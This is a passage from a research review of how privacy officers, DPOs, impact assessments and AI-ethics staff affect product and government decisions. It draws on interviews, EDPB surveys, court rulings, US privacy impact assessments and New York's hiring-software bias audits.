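Waldman, in *Industry Unbound* (2021), extended this work to nearly four years of research, including interviews with current and former employees, surveys and observation of design work. He concluded that privacy staff rarely had more than a marginal effect on the design of technology. Most of the privacy professionals he describes want to do a good job, and he attributes their limited effect to executives, who set their agenda, move money away from them, place them low in the hierarchy or far from the product teams, and favor a definition of privacy that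 covers little beyond notice, consent and security. He argues that people who are given only notice, consent and security tasks come to believe that this is what privacy means.

A reviewer trained in this way might check that the address-book app's privacy policy mentions the upload and that the app encrypts the data. The reviewer would then approve the app without asking why the company needs the names and numbers of people who don't use it. Because the reviewer would have seen the problem without recognizing it, adding staff with the same training wouldn't help.

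Waldman names exceptions, including the Firefox browser, the DuckDuckGo search engine, the Signal messaging app and Apple's notices about location tracking. Several of these products attract users because they promise privacy. That fits his view that a company's business interests affect its designs more than its privacy staff do, although a few examples can't establish it.

### Why the two accounts differ

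The two projects differ in almost every way that could affect the answer.

| | Bamberger and Mulligan | Waldman |
|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | Mainly heads of privacy, also regulators and lawyers | Privacy staff, lawyers, vendors and engineers |
| How they were found | Experts in the field named them as leaders | Conferences, referrals and mailing lists |
| Dates | 2008 to 2012 | 2016 to 2019, for the 2020 article |
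| European law | National laws under a 1995 directive | The GDPR, adopted in 2016 and applied from 2018 |
| Main subject | The officer's rank, staff and access | How companies understood the law and what reached design |

People's positions in their companies probably explain more of the disagreement than any decline in privacy officers' influence since around 2010. The GDPR may well have added paperwork, but it can't have caused the box-checking that former Google and Microsoft engineers described to Waldman. They spoke to him in 2016, about jobs they had already left, and the GDPR didn't apply until 2018. Some of what they described may even have happened while Bamberger and Mulligan were still doing their interviews.

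Much of what the two projects found can be true at the same time. An officer can report to the board, direct hundreds of people and still have little effect on the products that earn the most money. Waldman himself writes that engineers often failed to carry out what hardworking privacy officers intended, which can be true even if those officers described their rank and budgets accurately.

Bamberger and Mulligan disagree with Waldman about what happens when privacy becomes part of ordinary management. They call this the managerialization of privacy and favor it. Waldman uses the same word, which he takes from Edelman, for the process that empties the law of its content. Bamberger and Mulligan had given the best answer to him seven years earlier. They argued that if privacy is a job for lawyers, it comes up after the company has made its main design choices and spent a lot of money, when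 hardly anyone will recommend starting again. Making it part of product planning and internal audits gets it considered sooner. The box-checking that Waldman describes also resembles what they had seen in Spain and France, which they blamed on overly detailed rules.

Like Edelman, Waldman blames vague rules combined with duties to produce documents. Bamberger and Mulligan agree that vague rules leave much of the interpretation to companies. Citing a book that Edelman co-edited, they say unclear laws can make organizations pay more attention, because they have to work out what the law requires. But they think leaving interpretation to companies works best when outsiders can keep challenging it.

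The dispute is partly about whether anyone outside was still challenging the companies. Waldman thinks the challenge was weak, noting that the FTC brought only about ten privacy cases a year and that courts often turned away people who sued over misuse of their data. If he is right, Bamberger and Mulligan's theory predicts that privacy programs would become less substantive. Neither set of interviews can test this properly, because neither project followed the same companies as outside pressure changed.

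Each design also has its own limits. The privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed had an incentive to describe their jobs as important, and experts may have named them because they spoke well about privacy at conferences. Internal documents help only a little, since they can confirm that a company has 300 trained employees but not that those employees ever changed a product. Because the sample consists of leaders in the field, it can't show how appointing an officer affects an average company.

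The engineers Waldman interviewed could describe the reviews they took part in, but they may never have heard about a plan that a privacy officer stopped before it reached their team. People who have left a company may also remember its procedures less kindly than those who stayed do. Waldman gives no count of how many reviews led to changes, and he doesn't compare products from companies with strong and weak privacy teams. When he judges privacy work by the intrusive products on the market, he sees its failures much more easily than its successes. He has good evidence that box-checking happened at major companies, but much weaker evidence that privacy staff made almost no difference.

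A better study would trace what happened to every product proposal at a company over, say, a year. Even interviewing the privacy officer and the engineers about the same product would help, since they might well disagree about why it changed.

### People who own AI ethics

In the late 2010s, technology companies began hiring people to handle the ethical problems of their products, including AI. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd called them "ethics owners" in *Owning Ethics* (2019). In company jargon, to own something is to be responsible for it, often across departments that the owner doesn't control. A chief privacy officer is in much the same position, but by 2019 chief privacy officers had a recognized profession and a body of law to refer to, while ethics owners had to work out what their job was as they did it.

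Metcalf, Moss and boyd described three habits of thought in Silicon Valley that limited what ethics staff could do. One was the belief that talented engineers can be trusted to make ethical judgments themselves. Another was a preference for problems with a technical solution, which favors tools and checklists over harder questions such as whether to build a product at all. The third was the assumption that ethics has to be compatible with the company's success in the market. The last two have close parallels in Waldman's interviews, which describe privacy checklists and privacy staff who defend their work as good for business.

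Bogdana Rakova, Jingying Yang, Henriette Cramer and a colleague interviewed people who worked on responsible AI in industry for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Interviewees often complained that nobody was clearly accountable, that incentives discouraged the work and that companies acted only in response to outside pressure. The privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed had also depended on outside pressure, but they described it as a source of strength. This may be because they could point to a regulator that would still be there next year, while someone working on AI ethics around 2020 often had only the latest scandal, and executives could lose interest as it faded.

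*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and a colleague, is the most specific about what got in the way. The technology workers in this study had the job of bringing ethics into product development, and they described three obstacles:

- Companies organized their work around product launches, so an ethical concern competed with a deadline.
- Companies rewarded what they could measure, and ethics is hard to measure.
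- Frequent reorganizations broke up the working relationships that people needed to hear about a problem and get something done about it.

The first obstacle also appears in Waldman's interviews with engineers, who thought that the privacy team didn't want to hold up their work. Privacy is also hard to measure, but privacy programs partly got around this by joining companies' existing audits and risk reports. Doing so may have led to the narrow focus on company risk that Waldman criticizes. Neither Waldman nor Bamberger and Mulligan discuss reorganizations much, but these would do the most damage to the kind of network that Bamberger and Mulligan admired, in which a privacy officer relies on hundreds of people in other departments. A rapidly growing AI company probably reorganizes often.

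Ali and colleagues also found that raising ethical issues was personally risky for workers, especially those from marginalized groups. Unlike a DPO, they had no special legal protection in their role. Someone in that position can recognize a problem and sensibly decide not to report it, and an interviewer who speaks only with the department head may never learn about it.

These three studies are now mostly of historical interest, because they describe the industry before the current safety teams and the 2026 accord, and because they deal largely with harms such as unfair treatment by algorithms, while frontier safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks. But the obstacles they describe don't depend on the kind of harm. A launch date puts as much pressure on a reviewer worried about biological weapons as on one worried about bias. The safety reviewer may have a stronger case, because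 the possible harm is much greater.

In a more recent study, *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 AI developers from 12 European countries in the summer of 2024. Fourteen worked directly on AI systems, and the rest added AI features to other products. The developers ranked five groups of privacy risks by urgency, with little agreement, and discussed 18 ways to reduce them. Most knew about the available protections, but hardly anyone was using them, apart from a few methods such as anonymization.

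In this group, knowing about a remedy didn't lead to its use. The researchers sent participants the full interview guide beforehand, so some may have read up on the subject and seemed better informed than usual, but that wouldn't explain why so few had adopted the protections. Klymenko and colleagues didn't study ethics or safety staff, and their 25 volunteers don't represent all European developers.

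The developers said they weren't ready for future privacy risks, partly because users behave unpredictably and partly because the regulations were unclear. The privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed had gained influence from unclear rules, since their bosses needed someone to interpret the rules. The same uncertainty was mostly an obstacle for the developers, who had to build something that complied.

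## Surveys and inspections of data protection officers

In 2023, privacy regulators across Europe asked organizations and DPOs questions like how often a DPO hears about a plan in time and how often anyone takes the DPO's advice. Interviews with a few dozen people at well-known companies can't show this for ordinary DPOs. The EDPB's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) combines the responses and is probably the broadest evidence on the position of DPOs.

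### How the regulators asked

Twenty-five authorities took part. They contacted 42,875 organizations and 19,087 DPOs and received 17,490 answers. About 35% of the organizations replied, but only 12% of the DPOs did. Organizations that neglect their DPOs may well have been less likely to reply. Those that replied had a reason to make themselves look good, Phil Lee of the firm Digiphile told the IAPP, because a regulator could open an investigation after a bad answer.

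The authorities also used different methods. Six, including the French and the Swedish, questioned a small number of organizations in formal investigations. Austria's regulator questioned eleven banks, and all the answers came from the banks rather than their DPOs, according to the national reports published by the EDPB (2024). Others, such as the Belgian, Dutch and Spanish authorities, wrote to every DPO registered with them. Answers about compliance were more favorable in the formal investigations than in the anonymous mass surveys, as one would expect when the person asking can impose a fine.

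The EDPB calculated percentages for each authority and then mostly reported the median, so an authority with 10 answers counts as much as one with 10,257. A median of 22.5% is the middle authority's result, and the share among all European DPOs could be quite different.

### From consultation to decision

The GDPR requires organizations to consult the DPO on every issue that concerns personal data, but a median of 22.5% of respondents said that this happened all the time. A median of 28.0% said it happened 75% to 99% of the time, and a median of 14.0% said it happened 50% to 74% of the time.

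Even these figures may be too high, because the questionnaire let respondents decide what counted as an issue. If an app team doesn't think of uploading address books as a privacy matter, nobody will count it as a failure to consult the DPO. Even when colleagues do consult the DPO, they may not provide enough information. A median of 41.9% said that the DPO always had enough information, while 44.2% said "most of the time".

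The surveys did not test whether DPOs recognize problems, so the evidence on recognition is mostly about time and training. A median of 45.8% of DPOs worked full time in the role, and about a third served several organizations. Most received at most 24 hours of training a year. In an earlier Croatian study that the EDPB cites, 54% of 732 DPOs had no experience in data protection before taking the job. Public bodies gave their DPOs fewer resources. Where authorities surveyed only private companies, an average of 91% of respondents thought the DPO's resources were sufficient, compared with 66% where they surveyed only public bodies.

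Some DPOs also check impact assessments they wrote themselves, which makes them less likely to notice what is missing. A median of 32.9% of respondents said that the DPO drafts or carries out these assessments, although the GDPR makes that the company's job.

A DPO needs independence and access to top management to report a problem. A median of 13.8% of respondents said that the DPO receives instructions on how to do the job, which the GDPR forbids, and in eight countries the figure was above 20%. DPOs most often report to top management once or twice a year. In four countries, at least 30% of respondents said that nobody expected the DPO to report to top management. A twice-yearly report will usually come too late for a product that launches in three weeks, unless the DPO can also call the chief executive between reports.

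Between 0% and 4.35% of respondents, depending on the country, said a DPO had been dismissed or penalized for doing the job. Most respondents answered on behalf of the organization that would have imposed the penalty.

The results look best for the last step, a changed decision. A median of 53.9% said the organization followed its DPO's advice "very well", and 36.4% chose the next-best answer. But the survey didn't ask how much organizations would have had to give up to follow the advice. A company could follow its DPO's advice on fifty cookie banners, overrule it on the one important product, and still truthfully choose "very well".

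Written reasons for rejecting a data protection officer's advice would show which advice companies turn down. EU guidance recommends keeping them, though the GDPR doesn't require it. A median of 34.6% of respondents said that the organization always documents its reasons, and 21.4% didn't know or didn't want to answer. Some of that 21.4% may come from organizations that have never rejected any advice.

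Nobody should multiply these percentages together to estimate how many problems get fixed, because they count respondents, not problems.

### Officers and their employers

DPOs described their position less favorably than organizations did. The figures below are averages of national results, and every other row adds the two best answers together.

| Answer | Organizations | DPOs |
|---|---|---|
| The DPO is consulted all the time | 27.9% | 20.8% |
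| The DPO is consulted at least 75% of the time | 53.7% | 52.4% |
| The DPO always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The DPO has enough information always or most of the time | 90.7% | 85.1% |
| The DPO's advice is followed very well | 60.7% | 47.3% |
| The DPO's advice is followed very well or well | 91.4% | 85.1% |

The 13-point gap on advice may mean that employers exaggerate, but the two groups mostly come from different countries. Sixteen authorities contacted organizations, seven contacted DPOs, and only two contacted both. Spanish DPOs and Swedish organizations, for example, could differ because of who answered, real differences between the countries, or the formal investigation the Swedish organizations were under. The gap shrinks to about six points when the second-best answer is included, and on consultation it nearly disappears. DPOs seem more reluctant than employers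 to say "always", but few in either group described a DPO whom everyone ignores.

*In the DPO's Own Words*, a survey by the officers' own associations (Gaullier, Gilligan and colleagues), gives a darker picture. In spring 2024, 1,120 DPOs answered its anonymous questionnaire, which used many of the regulators' questions and added some about pressure at work. Only 15% said their organization consulted them all the time. Only 33% had never found their independence compromised, and half reported conflicts with management or manipulated information. When they disagreed with a decision, 68% could tell top management directly, but 26% had to go through their own manager first. Half said they wouldn't tell the regulator if someone compromised their independence.

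That last answer matters if regulators are expected to learn about trouble from insiders. The DPO is the regulator's contact in the company, yet many DPOs said they wouldn't use that contact to protect their own position. The respondents may not be typical of DPOs, since 78% worked in Germany or France, about half belonged to one of the associations, and people with a grievance may be more willing to spend half an hour on a questionnaire. The survey also counted fears and conflicts, while the EDPB had asked about actual dismissals and penalties. Both results can be right if most employers never need to punish a DPO because DPOs have learned to avoid saying things that would get them punished.

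### What inspectors found

Inspections depend less than surveys on what organizations choose to admit. In the EDPB's survey, only 12 of 15,108 organizations said they lacked a DPO they were legally required to have. In May 2022 alone, the French regulator, the CNIL, had ordered 22 municipalities to appoint one.

For the coordinated action, the CNIL sent questionnaires to 14 public and private bodies and visited several sites. According to the CNIL's *The role and resources of the data protection officer* (2024), the results were positive overall, and DPOs usually took part in decisions about personal data. But DPOs in local public bodies often worked alone, while those in private companies could generally manage a team. The CNIL still issued formal notices or warnings to several organizations, some for giving the DPO other work that created a conflict of interests and some for not involving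 the DPO enough. In a separate case, it fined a social-sector organization €10,000 for leaving its DPO out and not telling employees enough about the role.

Regulators elsewhere mostly found formal defects. Slovenia's regulator discovered in 2022 that about 520 public bodies hadn't told it who their DPO was. The bodies then did so, and the regulator imposed no sanctions. Croatia's regulator opened 417 enforcement actions as part of the 2023 campaign. An inspector can use a register or an organization chart to check whether a DPO exists and whom the DPO reports to. But the inspector would need access to a dangerous plan's history to find out whether the DPO noticed it and whether the company then changed it.

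A Dutch case comes closer to this. In 2022, the Dutch regulator fined the country's tax administration €3.7 million over a blacklist of people it suspected of fraud. Among other failings, the administration had waited more than a year before asking its DPO for advice on the list's risks. The DPO was competent to object but heard about the problem too late. The regulator hadn't set out to examine the DPO's role. The EDPB notes that in Dutch cases this kind of failure has mostly turned up as a secondary finding or an aggravating circumstance, so regulators may be missing others like it.

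### Whether DPOs prevent breaches and fines

The CNIL has also tried to work out what companies gain from having DPO. The CNIL's *What are the economic benefits of having a DPO for a company?* (2025) uses a survey of 3,625 DPOs from January 2024, which a French training agency ran for the labor ministry, and adds interviews with ten DPOs whom their professional association had put forward. The respondents named four kinds of benefit:

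- winning contracts
- avoiding fines
- avoiding data breaches
- managing data more efficiently

Winning contracts is the only benefit for which the CNIL gives a percentage. A DPO reassures customers who are about to hand over personal data, and 42% of respondents said this had helped their company in tenders. The figure was 50% among DPOs whose company regularly consulted them. A company can get much of this benefit even if its DPO never changes anything, because customers don't see the DPO's work, only the appointment. Edelman described judges who took an employer's grievance procedure as evidence of fair treatment, and a purchasing department may treat a DPO the same way.

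DPOs were more likely to say that they prevented fines and breaches if they worked in larger companies or in companies that saw compliance as an opportunity. The CNIL found no clear link between a company's size and its view of compliance. Of the DPOs, 58% worked in organizations that saw compliance as an opportunity and 42% in ones that saw it as a constraint.

Size and attitude probably matter, since DPOs in large companies usually spend more of their time on the role, and committed companies give them more resources and consult them more. A company whose business depends on personal data also has more to lose from a scandal. Interviewees at such companies feared reputational damage more than the fine.

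But committed companies would probably have been more careful with data anyway. The CNIL used principal component analysis, which finds answers that tend to occur together. This can show that well-resourced DPOs report more benefits, but not that the resources produced them. The CNIL calls DPOs a profitable investment, but this method can't establish that. The survey also included only DPOs, so the CNIL couldn't compare their companies with companies that had none.

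It is especially hard to find out by asking DPOs whether they prevented a breach. Suppose a DPO persuades a company to delete old customer files, and nobody steals any data for three years. The deletion may have deterred attackers, the security team may have fixed the servers, or no one may have attacked. The DPO can't tell which of these happened and has an interest in believing the first. To estimate prevented breaches, a researcher would need to know how many similar companies without a DPO, or with a weaker one, suffered breaches over the same years.

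Some of the interviews include concrete figures. One DPO reported that after staff training, the share of employees who clicked on suspicious links fell from 21% to 5%. Another, at a company with €150 million in revenue, said that complying with the GDPR had saved €400,000 in server costs. The training figure has no comparison group, and an IT department could have run the same course. The server savings are more informative, because a company can save that much only by changing its conduct to store less data. However, these figures come from only two of ten companies, all picked by a DPO association.

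### Independence in court

Courts have had to decide how far the GDPR protects DPOs from dismissal. In *Leistritz* (2022), a German company had dismissed its DPO when it outsourced her work during a reorganization. German law allowed dismissal only for a serious reason, and the company argued that this went beyond the GDPR, which merely forbids dismissing DPOs for performing their tasks. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country may protect DPOs more strongly than the GDPR does, as long as a company can still remove a DPO who is unqualified or does the job badly.

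The ruling was a win for German DPOs, but it also shows how limited the basic protection is. Without a law like Germany's, an employer that wants to remove an awkward DPO can give another reason, and a reorganization is easy to cite.

In *X-Fab Dresden* (2023), a company had removed its DPO after a state regulator objected that he also chaired the works council. The Court of Justice ruled that a DPO may have other duties but, to avoid a conflict of interest, may not hold a position that involves deciding why and how the organization processes personal data. National courts have to apply this test case by case. Works councils had been useful allies to the German DPOs whom Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed, but Germany's Federal Labor Court then decided that a council's chair generally can't be the DPO, because the council itself decides which employee data to request and how to use it.

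The survey suggests that many organizations would have trouble passing this test. A median of 17% of respondents told the regulators that their DPO takes part in decisions about processing personal data. In seven countries, more than 20% placed the DPO in top management. Either arrangement can look attractive because it gives the officer influence.

Regulators have fined a few companies for such arrangements. In April 2020, Belgium's regulator fined a company €50,000 because its DPO also ran the compliance, risk management and audit departments, and so decided how they used personal data. In September 2022, Berlin's regulator announced a fine of €525,000 against a subsidiary of an online retail group. Its DPO was also managing director of two group companies that processed personal data on the subsidiary's behalf, so he was supposed to monitor businesses that he ran. The regulator had warned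 the subsidiary the year before, but it kept him in the post.

In both cases the regulator could see the conflict of interest from outside the company, which makes such conflicts relatively easy to punish. A fine of half a million euros gives other companies a reason to check their organization charts, but much less reason to listen to the data protection officer they then appoint.

### Whether governments are loosening the duty

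As of early December 2026, no German or EU reform had relaxed the duty to appoint a DPO. Germany's draft law would relax it from 2028, but only for companies that the GDPR doesn't require to have one.

The governing coalition wants to go further. In July 2026, it announced plans for blanket exemptions from data protection law for small and medium-sized companies. Dachwitz (2026) estimated in *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen* that the exemptions would cover 99% of German businesses. Germany can't grant them by itself, because the GDPR is EU law.

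Under a separate German plan, the states would lose their supervision of businesses and the federal commissioner's office would grow, as Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten*. The Bundesregierung's *Reform der Datenschutzaufsicht im Kabinett* (2026) presents the plan as a way to make data protection law more uniform and ease the burden on companies. The plan would change who inspects private companies' DPOs, but not which companies need one.

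The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would not change the GDPR's articles on DPOs. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) also lists an omnibus regulation on a separate duty, the records that companies must keep of their data processing. Together, the EU changes would reduce some of the paperwork around DPOs but would not remove the officers.

The officers' association BvD (2026) cites the rising number of complaints as a reason to keep the German rule. The increase may mean that companies need DPOs more than before, but it may also mean that existing DPOs aren't preventing the problems people complain about.

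### Privacy staff take on AI

Large organizations are giving their privacy staff responsibility for AI as well. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (Yener, Hassan and Bashir, 2026) cites IAPP surveys in which 55% of privacy departments were directly responsible for AI governance, meaning the rules and checks an organization applies to its AI systems, and 69% of chief privacy officers had duties in AI oversight. In a 2025 survey, 77% of respondents reported active work on AI governance. The IAPP sells training and certificates in both privacy and AI governance, so it benefits from this trend.

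Job advertisements provide a check that doesn't rely on self-reports by privacy staff. Yener and colleagues collected 1,143 American privacy job postings from LinkedIn and Indeed in the summer of 2025 and searched the text for terms related to AI. The term "artificial intelligence" appeared in 51% of the postings, and 68 job titles, about 6%, included "AI". Some employers had extended an existing job, turning a "Global Privacy Counsel" into a "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". The IAPP's AI governance certificate appeared only 16 times, compared with 373 times for its best-known privacy certificate.

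The 51% probably overstates how many of these jobs involve overseeing AI. Employers now mention AI in advertisements for all sorts of jobs, and Yener and colleagues had no sample of other professions for comparison. One of their search terms was "data privacy and ai governance", which would have returned some of the AI titles. They also left out AI governance jobs advertised separately from privacy, so their data can't show whether companies prefer to hire specialists. And the person hired may not end up doing the work advertised.

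In the survey by Gaullier and colleagues, 72% of DPOs thought that DPOs should oversee how their organizations implement laws such as the EU's AI Act. The EDPB is more wary, because extra roles can create conflicts of interest and take time that many DPOs don't have. A DPO who helps decide how a company uses an AI system would face the same kind of conflict as the officers in the Belgian and Berlin cases.

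In American state governments, privacy officers' new duties can outgrow their authority. *Privacy Persevering* (2026), a survey by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, got replies from all 28 state chief privacy officers then in post. Ninety percent helped set policy on AI, up from 77% in 2024, and 68% took part in AI risk assessments. But only 36% could enforce privacy policies across the executive branch, and only six states had a defined privacy budget. Most of the officers helped approve technology purchases, but one reported usually being the last person to see a contract, after the state had already awarded it and with little time to read it.

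## What impact assessments contain and whether they change anything

The existence of an impact assessment proves little about whether it changed the system. A state privacy officer who first sees a contract after the award can still complete an assessment, and the file will show that the state considered the risks, even though it was too late to do much about them. An assessment may also omit the serious problem or lead to no changes. Auditors can count missing assessments, and an expert reader can often spot an empty one. To show that an assessment changed a system, someone has to know what the earlier design was and why it changed.

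### Filling in a DPIA

A DPIA begins with a description of what the company plans to do. The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) has fields for the companies involved, the personal data, the purposes, any secondary uses and the technical means. For the app that uploads address books, a candid answer would say that it copies the names and numbers of people who have never installed it. The app team could instead write that it processes contact data to help users find friends, which is true but doesn't mention that the app collects data about non-users.

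The company must then judge whether the upload is necessary and proportionate. To do this seriously, the team would compare designs, such as letting users pick the friends they want to invite. It is easier for the team to restate the purpose and say that the upload is necessary because the feature suggests friends from users' address books. The team can hardly conclude otherwise once it has defined the feature that way.

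The assessment then covers the risks to people and the measures against them. Suppose the company scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 4, multiplies them and treats a result of 9 or more as a high risk. It gives a leak of the address books a 3 on both scales, for a score of 9. Then it adds encryption and lowers the likelihood to 2, so the score falls to 6. But the company has assessed only the risk of a leak. The people in the address books also lose control of their data with every upload, and encryption doesn't prevent that.

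Regulators don't have to accept such scores. FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks low and was still fined under Article 35, according to Rijo (2026), in *DPIA*.

The company must also ask its DPO for advice, but it may do so after the form is finished and the launch date is set. About a third of respondents told the regulators in 2023 that the DPO fills in the form personally. If the DPO objects, the company can record the objection and go ahead.

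The people who choose the score usually know that the drop from 9 to 6 also spares the company from consulting the regulator and waiting for its advice.

Until now, DPIA templates have differed from country to country (Ravia and Hammer, *EDPB Launches Public Consultation on Harmonized DPIA Template*, 2026). The EDPB adopted a common template in March 2026 and took comments on it until 9 June. Companies don't have to use it, but the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* says the template's predefined fields will prompt complete answers. National regulators are to adopt it or align their own templates with it. The EU's proposed Digital Omnibus may eventually make the common template compulsory (Matheson, *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*, 2026).

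A standard form makes it harder to skip a stage and easier for a regulator to compare companies. It doesn't make the app team more candid about the address books. It also makes length a poor sign of effort, because the template itself can be long. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines a DPIA with an assessment of how an AI system affects fundamental rights, runs to 64 pages.

### Two border programs under one law

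*Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) uses published American privacy impact assessments (PIAs) to compare two programs that planned to put radio chips in travel documents. Both programs fell under the E-Government Act and the same guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The guidance told agencies to identify privacy risks, discuss alternatives, explain the final design, and state which choices they had made because of the PIA.

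In February 2005, the State Department proposed a new passport with a chip that would hold the information on the data page and a digital photo. The privacy impact assessment (PIA) was a page and a half long, never mentioned radio technology and identified no risks. Yet since January 2003 officials had been discussing "skimming", or reading the chip from a distance without the owner's knowledge, which could let a stranger pick out an American in a crowd. The department didn't order tests for skimming until February 2005, months after it had finished the PIA. It also rejected encryption because the chip held only what anyone could see on the data page, although a stranger would have to get hold of the passport to see that page.

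After outside criticism, the department added shielding to the cover, a code that limited access to authorized readers, and encryption, and the rollout slipped by a year. These changes made the passport safer, but they weren't a result of the PIA, which the department had completed without proposing any of them. By then it was late to ask whether the passport should have a radio chip at all, and Bamberger and Mulligan found that the department never asked. The PIA was short, which was typical of the department. In Senate testimony, CDT (2008), a digital rights group, said that most State Department PIAs ran to one or two pages, compared with 25 to 35 at the Department of Homeland Security.

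The Department of Homeland Security wanted to use radio tags in US-VISIT, its system for recording foreign visitors' arrivals and departures. Each tag would hold only a number that pointed to a record in the department's database, so a stranger who read the tag would not learn the visitor's name. The department wrote two privacy impact assessments (PIAs) for US-VISIT, of eight and 33 pages, with charts of the threats and the measures against them. Its chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, also met with privacy and immigration groups. Bamberger and Mulligan report that issues raised in these meetings and in experts' comments influenced later PIAs and the final design, but they don't name a feature that changed.

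In February 2007 the department gave up on the tags. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the PIA process and the scrutiny around it did a lot to bring this about. They may be right, but Congress's auditors had reported a month earlier that the tags couldn't confirm that the person leaving the country was the one who had entered. The department might have dropped the tags for that reason even if nobody had raised a privacy concern.

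The page counts probably exaggerate the contrast, too. DHS published its first US-VISIT assessment in January 2004 and updated it that September to cover more travelers and border crossings. Public notice of the radio tags followed in 2005. The long documents therefore seem to have dealt mainly with the whole entry system, a much bigger subject than a passport chip. Even this model PIA came out only when the system was already going into operation.

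### Why Homeland Security took its assessments more seriously

Bamberger and Mulligan give three explanations, and the best supported is the privacy officer's standing. Homeland Security was the first federal agency required by statute to have a privacy officer. Kelly reported directly to Secretary Tom Ridge and kept the department and the White House from editing her office's PIAs. She could also take her findings to Congress and the press. At the State Department, privacy was one of many duties of the assistant secretary for administration, and that post was vacant for more than a year after May 2005.

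Kelly also had an expert staff that included lawyers and technologists, and she placed privacy officers inside the operating divisions, including one at US-VISIT. This arrangement resembled the network that the same researchers later admired in companies, and it made plans more likely to reach someone who could recognize a problem in them.

Their other explanation is a committee of outside experts, mostly from business and universities, which met quarterly and set its own agenda. Officials had to explain their projects to people whose views they couldn't predict. But the department had already published both PIAs when it announced the committee's first members in February 2005, so the committee can't be the reason those PIAs were good. It may have had more influence on the department's decision about the tags.

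Two programs aren't enough to show which of these factors made the difference. Homeland Security was a new department without settled habits, and part of the account comes from an interview with Kelly. After she left, the post stayed empty for ten months, a less active officer took over, and a new policy office drew authority away from the post. The statute that created the post hadn't changed, so the post's influence seems to have depended heavily on who held it and on Ridge's support.

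Environmental law suggests that impact assessments have more effect when outsiders enforce them. Congress modeled PIAs roughly on environmental impact statements, which a 1969 law requires federal agencies to write. Many agencies resisted at first. Then courts began to halt projects over inadequate statements, and a White House council issued detailed instructions and coordinated the agencies' work. Agency staff credited this outside pressure with making them consider the environment in their decisions. By early 2008, according to Bamberger and Mulligan, nobody had challenged a PIA in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has since sued to stop the Postal Service's law enforcement arm from using facial recognition at least until the agency completed its PIAs, as EPIC's *GAO Report* notes.

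### Missing and late assessments

Homeland Security, which produced the model PIA, had one of the worst records for completing PIAs. In OMB's report for 2006, which Bamberger and Mulligan cite, the department had no complete or current PIA for 76% of the systems that needed one. The figure was 63% at the Defense Department, 50% at the Environmental Protection Agency and 16% across the government. The State Department, which wrote the page-and-a-half passport PIA, did far better by this measure. It claimed PIAs for 151% of its systems, apparently because it counted them differently.

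Homeland Security's inspector general later found that the privacy office had no controls to make sure staff completed the required documents, according to Biometric Update's *Is data privacy a priority for DHS?*

The broadest recent survey is *Dedicated Leadership Can Improve Programs and Address Challenges* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In it, 13 of 24 major agencies said their privacy staff didn't always know about every system that needed a PIA, and one of the 13 said they never did. Some systems, such as cloud services and older software put to a new use, may never go through the security approval that normally triggers a PIA. A year earlier, GAO found that 13 of 14 agencies didn't know which outside facial recognition systems their own employees were using, so they couldn't assess those systems.

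When agencies do write a PIA, they often start too late to affect the system's design. Six of the 24 agencies said they always started early enough, and the other 18 said they sometimes did. One agency often wrote its PIAs when a system was mostly or wholly finished. Experts told GAO that a PIA written that late usually just describes the program as it is. Thirteen agencies couldn't always hold other offices accountable for starting on time. Half of the 24 had given the top privacy job to their chief information officer or a deputy, who had many other duties.

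Yet 20 of the 24 agencies said PIAs were generally beneficial for affecting system design. This can be true if only the early PIAs make a difference. But the agencies were rating their own work, and the examples they gave GAO mostly describe staff who examined a system more thoroughly or became more aware of privacy. These examples are weak evidence that an agency collected less data or dropped a feature.

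A completed PIA can also leave out an important issue. CyberScoop reported that members of Congress asked the Internal Revenue Service why one of its PIAs had failed to address facial recognition. Agencies' wish for easier paperwork may add to this problem. Three agencies told GAO that they wanted a more standardized form, but OMB's privacy staff replied that a PIA shouldn't be a "check-the-box" exercise. In January 2024, more than twenty years after the law passed, OMB was still asking the public how PIAs could reduce privacy risks more effectively, including those that AI makes worse, according to EPIC (2024).

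Comparable figures for Europe are scarce because companies rarely publish their DPIAs. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many large technology companies, and its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews its work on AI from 2021 to 2025, including its recommendations and common faults in companies' documents. The regulator believes it secured significant improvements in compliance (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). That is plausible, since companies have good reason to listen to an authority that can fine them. But the regulator is judging its own success, and improvements it demanded don't show that the companies' DPIAs would have led to the same changes without the regulator's intervention.

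### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied a related approach to AI. It requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell applicants about the tool. A bias audit is narrower than an impact assessment. The auditor calculates how often the tool favors people of each sex and race, usually when the tool is already in use.

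Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The women's selection rate is 0.4 and the men's is 0.5, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 only requires employers to publish the ratios, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing it.

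For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in the fall of 2023. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't tell an employer that has no such tool from one that ignores the law, which Wright and colleagues call null compliance.

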